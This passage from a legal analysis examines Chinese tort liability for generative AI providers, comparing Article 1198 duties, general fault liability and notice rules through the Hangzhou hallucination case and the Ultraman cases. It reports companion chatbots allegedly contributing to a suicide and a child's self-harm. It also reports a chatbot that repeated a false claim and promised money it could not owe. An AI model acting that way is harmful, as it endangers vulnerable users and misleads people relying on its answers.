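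The interests at stake also differ, because the hotel and ski slope cases concern personal injury and property. Article 1198 refers to harm to others in general, so its wording does not exclude harm to reputation or copyright. But cases about physical security give a court little guidance on how carefully a company should check whether a sentence is defamatory or a drawing resembles a cartoon character. Yang's proposed limits include a fair use defence, which a hotel does not need, and this shows how far the duty has moved from physical safety. Even Article 38(2) of the E-Commerce Law covers only goods and services that affect life and health.

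### Companion chatbots

The comparison is closer for chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners, because the harm can be physical and the victim is often the user. Dong and Wang describe two cases involving children. A 14-year-old in Florida shot himself in February 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In China, media reported in June 2025 that an AI chat app had induced a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist.

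A chatbot user is in the provider's "premises", often for hours at a time, and may trust the chatbot more than a hotel guest trusts the porter. The provider runs the conversation and can interrupt it. Harm can occur without any wrongdoing by a third party, so the first paragraph of Article 1198 is the closest model, and Yang's supplementary liability would not apply.

Some companion cases are more complicated because the user harms another person. In a lawsuit filed in California in December 2025, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT worsened a man's paranoid delusions and contributed to his killing his mother and himself. The mother, like the victim in a robbery case, was harmed by another person, and she may never have used the service.

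Causation would be hard to prove even when only the user is harmed. A court should be less willing to hold a ten-year-old mainly responsible than an adult like the rooftopper. But the victim's family would still have to show that a warning, an interruption or a call to a parent would have made the harm less likely.

Since 15 July 2026, China has had special rules for these services. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued them on 10 April, as Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. The rules cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists requirements that include safety assessments,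 measures against addiction and stronger protection for minors and elderly users. According to Dong and Wang, Article 13 of the rules also requires providers to identify users at risk, intervene when the danger is high and respond to emergencies.

These duties resemble a hotel's duty to watch for trouble and send help, but they do not come from Article 1198. The Cyberspace Administration's December 2025 draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*, listed the Civil Code first among its legal bases. In the final version, which the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) translated into Japanese, Article 1 lists laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and a regulation protecting minors online, but not the Code. The list ends with "etc.", so the omission does not rule out a civil claim, but it makes it harder to present the rules as an application of the Code's security-protection duty.

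Dong and Wang criticise the rules for deciding who gets special protection by age alone, which leaves out adults with mental illness. They propose a risk assessment before a user can open highly immersive functions, modelled on the checks that financial firms make before selling risky investments. Providers would use the results to adjust the service and would not normally exclude anyone. Even without this reform, a court applying a general standard of reasonable care could take a user's mental state into account, at least if the conversations had made it obvious.

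Lawyers who write about companion chatbots have argued for liability without relying on Article 1198. In *Determining liability in first AI chatbot lawsuit*, Su considers how Chinese law would treat the Florida case and prefers to classify the chatbot as a product, which would make the producer strictly liable. Failing that, Su would rely on a duty of care and expect "elevated safeguarding duties" from a company that offers intimate conversation. Su treats the safety measures that Character.AI introduced after the death as effectively an admission of negligence. This goes too far, because the measures show that the company could have done more but don't establish that a reasonable company would already have done it.

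Tang Jing (2023), in *注意力经济下陪伴式人工智能平台的侵权责任*, would keep fault liability for companion platforms but require the platform to prove that it was not at fault. This would help families more than renaming the duty would, because the provider holds the conversation records and knows how the system works. But courts could presume fault only if a specific legal provision allowed it.

The 2026 rules make Article 1198 less necessary for the chatbots it fits best. If a provider ignores a user in obvious danger, the victim can cite the rules' express obligation to intervene and argue that the provider was at fault under Article 1165(1). Departmental rules do not decide a civil claim by themselves, but they give a court a more precise measure of reasonable care than a comparison with a hotel's duty does.

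## The rival basis: ordinary fault for the provider's own output

The hotel comparison treats an AI provider as a business that failed to stop harm. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, argues that when a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, the provider itself has acted. The provider is then liable under general fault liability, and a court does not need to find a special duty. Cheng's 2026 article deals with damage to reputation, but much of its reasoning would apply to other harm.

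### Why the output counts as the provider's act

Cheng first asks who acted. Like Yang, Cheng answers that it was the provider, because software is not a legal person.

A service that only carries other people's content can rely on the notice and knowledge rules in Articles 1195 to 1197. Cheng denies AI providers this protection because a generative system makes something new rather than transmitting what its users supply.

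Cheng's main reason is that the provider controls the data, algorithm and model. Careless or prejudiced labelling, for example, can build a risk of defamation into the model. Cheng also points out that Chinese regulations require providers to prevent false and harmful output. This second reason is weaker, because a hotel must also guard against assaults, yet an assault is not considered the hotel's own act. The argument from control fits a company that trains its own model better than one that rents a model through a programming interface.

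The provider is not automatically liable for all harm that follows from its output. A user may have contributed to the harm, or an outsider may have poisoned the training data. Cheng leaves these complications to the rules on fault, multiple wrongdoers and defences. The victim must prove fault to obtain damages, but not to obtain an order that the provider stop infringing a personality right such as reputation (Article 995).

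Suppose Zhang asks a chatbot whether the actor Li was punished for tax evasion, and it wrongly answers yes. Zhang now thinks less of Li, so Li may have a claim. If Li had asked the question and nobody else saw the answer, Li's reputation would normally be unharmed. In Cheng's view, Li could not create a claim by forwarding the answer to others.

### What is left of the hotel comparison

The hotel comparison is of little use when a model errs without wrongdoing by anyone else. According to Feng Jue, Chinese courts needed the security-protection duty because a criminal's act came between the hotel's carelessness and the guest's injury. There is no such intervening act when a provider's chatbot defames someone through its own error, so the second paragraph of Article 1198, on harm by third parties, does not apply. A court could still apply the first paragraph by analogy, but that also requires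 fault, so the victim would gain little and would face a dispute over whether the article's list covers providers.

Companion chatbots are a partial exception. If a provider ignores signs that a user is about to commit suicide, the complaint may be about the provider's failure to call for help rather than anything the chatbot wrote. Cheng's argument about output does not cover that failure.

The comparison holds better when a user deliberately misuses the tool, because someone else then chose to cause harm. Even so, Cheng would not make the provider's liability secondary to the user's. If the provider knew or should have known that a user was producing defamatory material and did nothing, Cheng would treat it as having helped the user and hold it jointly and severally liable under Article 1169(1).

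Cheng classes this as intentional wrongdoing, which is odd for a provider that only should have known. The result is almost the same as under the knowledge rule, which Cheng had excluded. The two approaches differ mainly when the provider had no reason to know of the particular user. The provider would then not be liable under the knowledge rule, but under Cheng's approach it could still be negligent, for example because it trained the model badly.

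Law professor Xu Wei relies on Article 1175 to argue that the damages a provider owes should exclude downstream harm. That article makes a third party who causes damage liable for it, but it does not make the third party solely liable. It is therefore a weak basis for excusing a provider whose carelessness contributed to the harm.

### How a court would decide whether the provider was negligent

Cheng proposes a test in two steps. A court first asks whether the provider broke a statutory duty meant to keep output accurate or prevent harmful content. If it did, the court treats the breach itself as negligence. The Interim Measures contain many of the relevant duties:

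- **Article 4:** do not generate prohibited content, including false and harmful information; respect other people's reputation and other rights; take effective measures to prevent discrimination and to make output more accurate and reliable.
- **Article 7:** use lawful sources of training data and take effective measures to improve the data's quality, including its truth and accuracy.
- **Article 8:** write clear and workable rules for labelling data, check samples of the labels and supervise the people who do the work.
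- **Article 12:** label generated content.
- **Article 14:** on discovering unlawful content, stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities; also act against users who misuse the service.
- **Article 15:** run a complaints system, through which people can ask for corrections.

Cheng reads such rules as duties of conduct, so a provider that took the required measures has not broken them merely because the model still produced a false answer.

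If the provider complied, or no statutory duty applied, the court moves to the second step and asks whether the provider could have prevented the error, given the type of service and the technology of the time. Article 998 of the Code adds factors such as the extent of the harm and the degree of fault. Cheng also quotes a Hangzhou copyright judgment that considered the feasibility and cost of a safer design, and the effect of liability on the industry. Under that judgment, a provider is not at fault if it can prove that it took measures in line with current technology. In practice, the provider therefore has to do much of the proving, although Article 1165(1) puts the burden of proof on the victim.

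Cheng's most practical suggestion is that courts should judge a chatbot's errors differently depending on whether it was searching the web. If it was not, the court should allow for the difficulty of eliminating errors. If it was, the provider is partly repeating what others have published and must make reasonable checks. A working link to a real source is normally enough, even if the source is wrong, but an invented link or a quotation that appears nowhere online shows negligence. A victim can prove either without access to the company's records.

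Not everyone accepts fault as the basis. Xu Wei notes that one expert draft of an AI law would presume fault, while another would presume it only for "critical" AI. Xu also cites his own earlier article in favour of strict liability.

### Xiong Qi's case for the notice rule

Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, disagrees with Cheng's starting point, at least for copyright. Xiong argues that the platform does not store the infringing picture in advance or offer it to the public. It also cannot decide what a picture will contain, since the same prompt can produce different results, and the user decides whether to publish it. Xiong therefore regards the provider as an online service and would apply the notice and knowledge rules, by analogy with cases about storage services and search engines.

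On this view, a platform should have known of an infringement if it steered users towards infringing prompts. Otherwise, its duties mostly begin after a problem appears. If a particular prompt reliably produces infringing pictures, the platform must adjust the model. After receiving a valid notice, it must label the disputed content and give users an effective way to object. Xiong rejects a duty to adjust the model or delete training material in advance, because nobody can yet reliably identify which data caused an infringement.

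Article 22 of the Interim Measures defines providers as offering a service, but Article 9 gives them the responsibilities of content producers. Xiong argues that the Measures are public law and cannot decide who is liable for copyright infringement. This weakens Cheng's argument that regulatory duties make the output the provider's own act, but a court could still use the Measures as evidence of what a careful provider would do.

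The comparison with search engines works best when a user asks for a famous character by name, but it works badly when the output contains an invented criminal conviction. A search engine links to a page that someone else wrote, and the victim can sue that person. A chatbot's false statement may have no other author, and a user who asked an innocent question has done nothing wrong. The notice rule makes a service liable together with a wrongdoing user, so it does not fit this case.

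Xiong's point about unpredictability better supports finding that a provider was not negligent than attributing its output to someone else. In practice, a platform would usually owe nothing for the first infringement under Xiong's approach, while under Cheng's a provider would have to pay if reasonable precautions would have prevented it.

### The Hangzhou hallucination case

The Hangzhou Internet Court applied general fault liability in China's first case about an AI "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact. The fullest account is 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026). On 29 June 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a college. The answer included a nonexistent campus, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*.

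When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After Liang gave it information from the college's website, the chatbot acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. According to a Xinhua report in 浙江法治报 (2026), Liang sued the company on 25 July for 9,999 yuan.

The court held that the promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person, so it could neither make a promise of its own nor act as the company's agent. The company had not used the model to express an intention to pay, and had never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output. Liang also could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.

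The court then classified the chatbot as a service, which ruled out strict product liability. It gave four reasons:

- The service had no specific use against which anyone could test its quality.
- Its information was not normally highly dangerous.
- The provider could not sufficiently foresee or control what it generated.
- Strict liability might hold back the industry.

The court and Cheng both arrive at Article 1165(1), but the court's third reason for doing so fits poorly with Cheng's argument that the provider has real control over output.

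Liang complained of a lost chance to apply and the cost of checking the information and suing. Because these were purely economic losses, the court would not treat the false answer as wrongful in itself. Liang had to show that the company had broken a duty of care, which the court divided into three parts:

1. The provider must strictly review toxic, harmful and unlawful content.
2. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with more immediate warnings where important interests are at stake.
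3. It must use measures common in the industry to make answers reliable.

In a comment printed with the newspaper's account, Cheng describes the first part as a duty of result, under which a provider is at fault as soon as prohibited content appears. This is hard to reconcile with the later article, which associates duties of result with strict liability and treats the statutory duties as duties of conduct. The difference matters for defamation because a false accusation of crime is both inaccurate and potentially unlawful, and a duty of result would come close to imposing strict liability for it.

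The company met the second part with notices on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It met the third with techniques including retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. The court also found no evidence of loss and no sign that the false answer had substantially influenced Liang's application. It dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

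Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade division, told Xinhua that fault depended partly on whether the developer had used measures that were common in the industry and had proved effective. This is less demanding than requiring whatever was technically possible, since an entire industry can be careless. Xinhua also cites a February 2025 report by a Tsinghua University team that found hallucination rates above 19% in several popular models on factual tests, so matching the industry average was not a high standard.

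#### When the court decided the case

The court gave its judgment in December 2025 at the latest. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, cites a court notice of 29 December announcing that the judgment had taken effect. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG therefore dates the dismissal too late, to January 2026. A first-instance judgment takes effect only after the 15-day appeal period, so the parties had probably received it by mid-December.

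#### Did the court use Article 1198?

The published accounts mention Article 1165(1) and the Interim Measures, but not Article 1198. The full judgment was not public when CTILS published its article in February 2026. CTILS reports that the court said services for healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship must meet "special security protection obligations". This phrase may translate the Chinese name of the Article 1198 duty, but the court was apparently describing a higher standard of care for sensitive services. The remark did not affect the result, because Liang had used an ordinary information service.

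### The Ultraman cases

The Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) had already found a provider careless on 8 February 2024. According to Wu Nan (2025), in *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察*, the provider's website generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman for its users. The provider said that another company had supplied the model, but the court rejected this defence because the Interim Measures also cover providers that use a programming interface.

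The court found the operator at fault because it had no complaints system, no warning about the risk of infringement and no labels on its AI-generated pictures. It ordered the operator to stop generating similar pictures and pay 10,000 yuan of the 300,000 claimed. Wu Nan's account lists the Copyright Law and the Interim Measures as the legal bases and does not mention Article 1198.

The reasoning leaves a gap in causation, because none of the three missing measures would have stopped the website from producing an Ultraman picture. A keyword filter might have, and the operator added one after the lawsuit began, which the court took into account when it set the damages.

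In a separate Ultraman case, users had uploaded pictures to train models on a platform. The Hangzhou Internet Court found that the platform had contributed to infringement, as Hogan Lovells reports, and the appeal court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024. The Hangzhou and Guangzhou courts differed partly because the Guangzhou website produced the character from a simple request, while the Hangzhou users supplied the pictures. Cheng's approach suits the Guangzhou case, and Xiong's is better suited to the Hangzhou case.

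Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) compares these two cases with a Shanghai judgment of 3 November 2025 about Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. An AI image platform was among the defendants. The OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025) reports that the court held a user liable. The user had to pay 50,000 yuan. In April 2026, Xiao Wan still described AI providers' liability as a question with few precedents.

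### What the choice of basis changes

If a model's error causes harm and nobody else is to blame, the choice between Article 1198 and ordinary fault makes little difference to payment. Under either basis, a careless provider is primarily liable and has no user from whom to recover the money.

The differences appear when a user deliberately causes harm. Cheng does not specify which rule applies if the provider was careless but had no reason to know about that user. The most likely rule is Article 1172, under which the provider and the user would each be liable for a proportionate share.

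| | Article 1198, second paragraph | General fault: provider careless but unaware of the user's wrong | General fault: provider knew or should have known and did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose fault matters | The user is liable for the harm; the provider neglected its duty | User and provider, each for its own part | User and provider, as wrongdoer and helper |
| When the provider pays | Last, and only up to its share | At once, but only its share | At once, and the whole sum if the victim asks |
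| Recourse against the user | For everything it paid | None | For anything above its own share |

In the earlier example of Sun's altered portraits, a careless provider with a 40% share would owe 20,000 yuan immediately under Article 1172. It would owe this even if Sun could pay for all the harm, and it could not recover the money from Sun.

The order of payment matters especially when the user is anonymous. Under supplementary liability, the provider can argue that the victim must first pursue the user. Under general fault liability, the victim can sue the provider alone, but it may still be hard to prove how the harm happened if the user can't be found.
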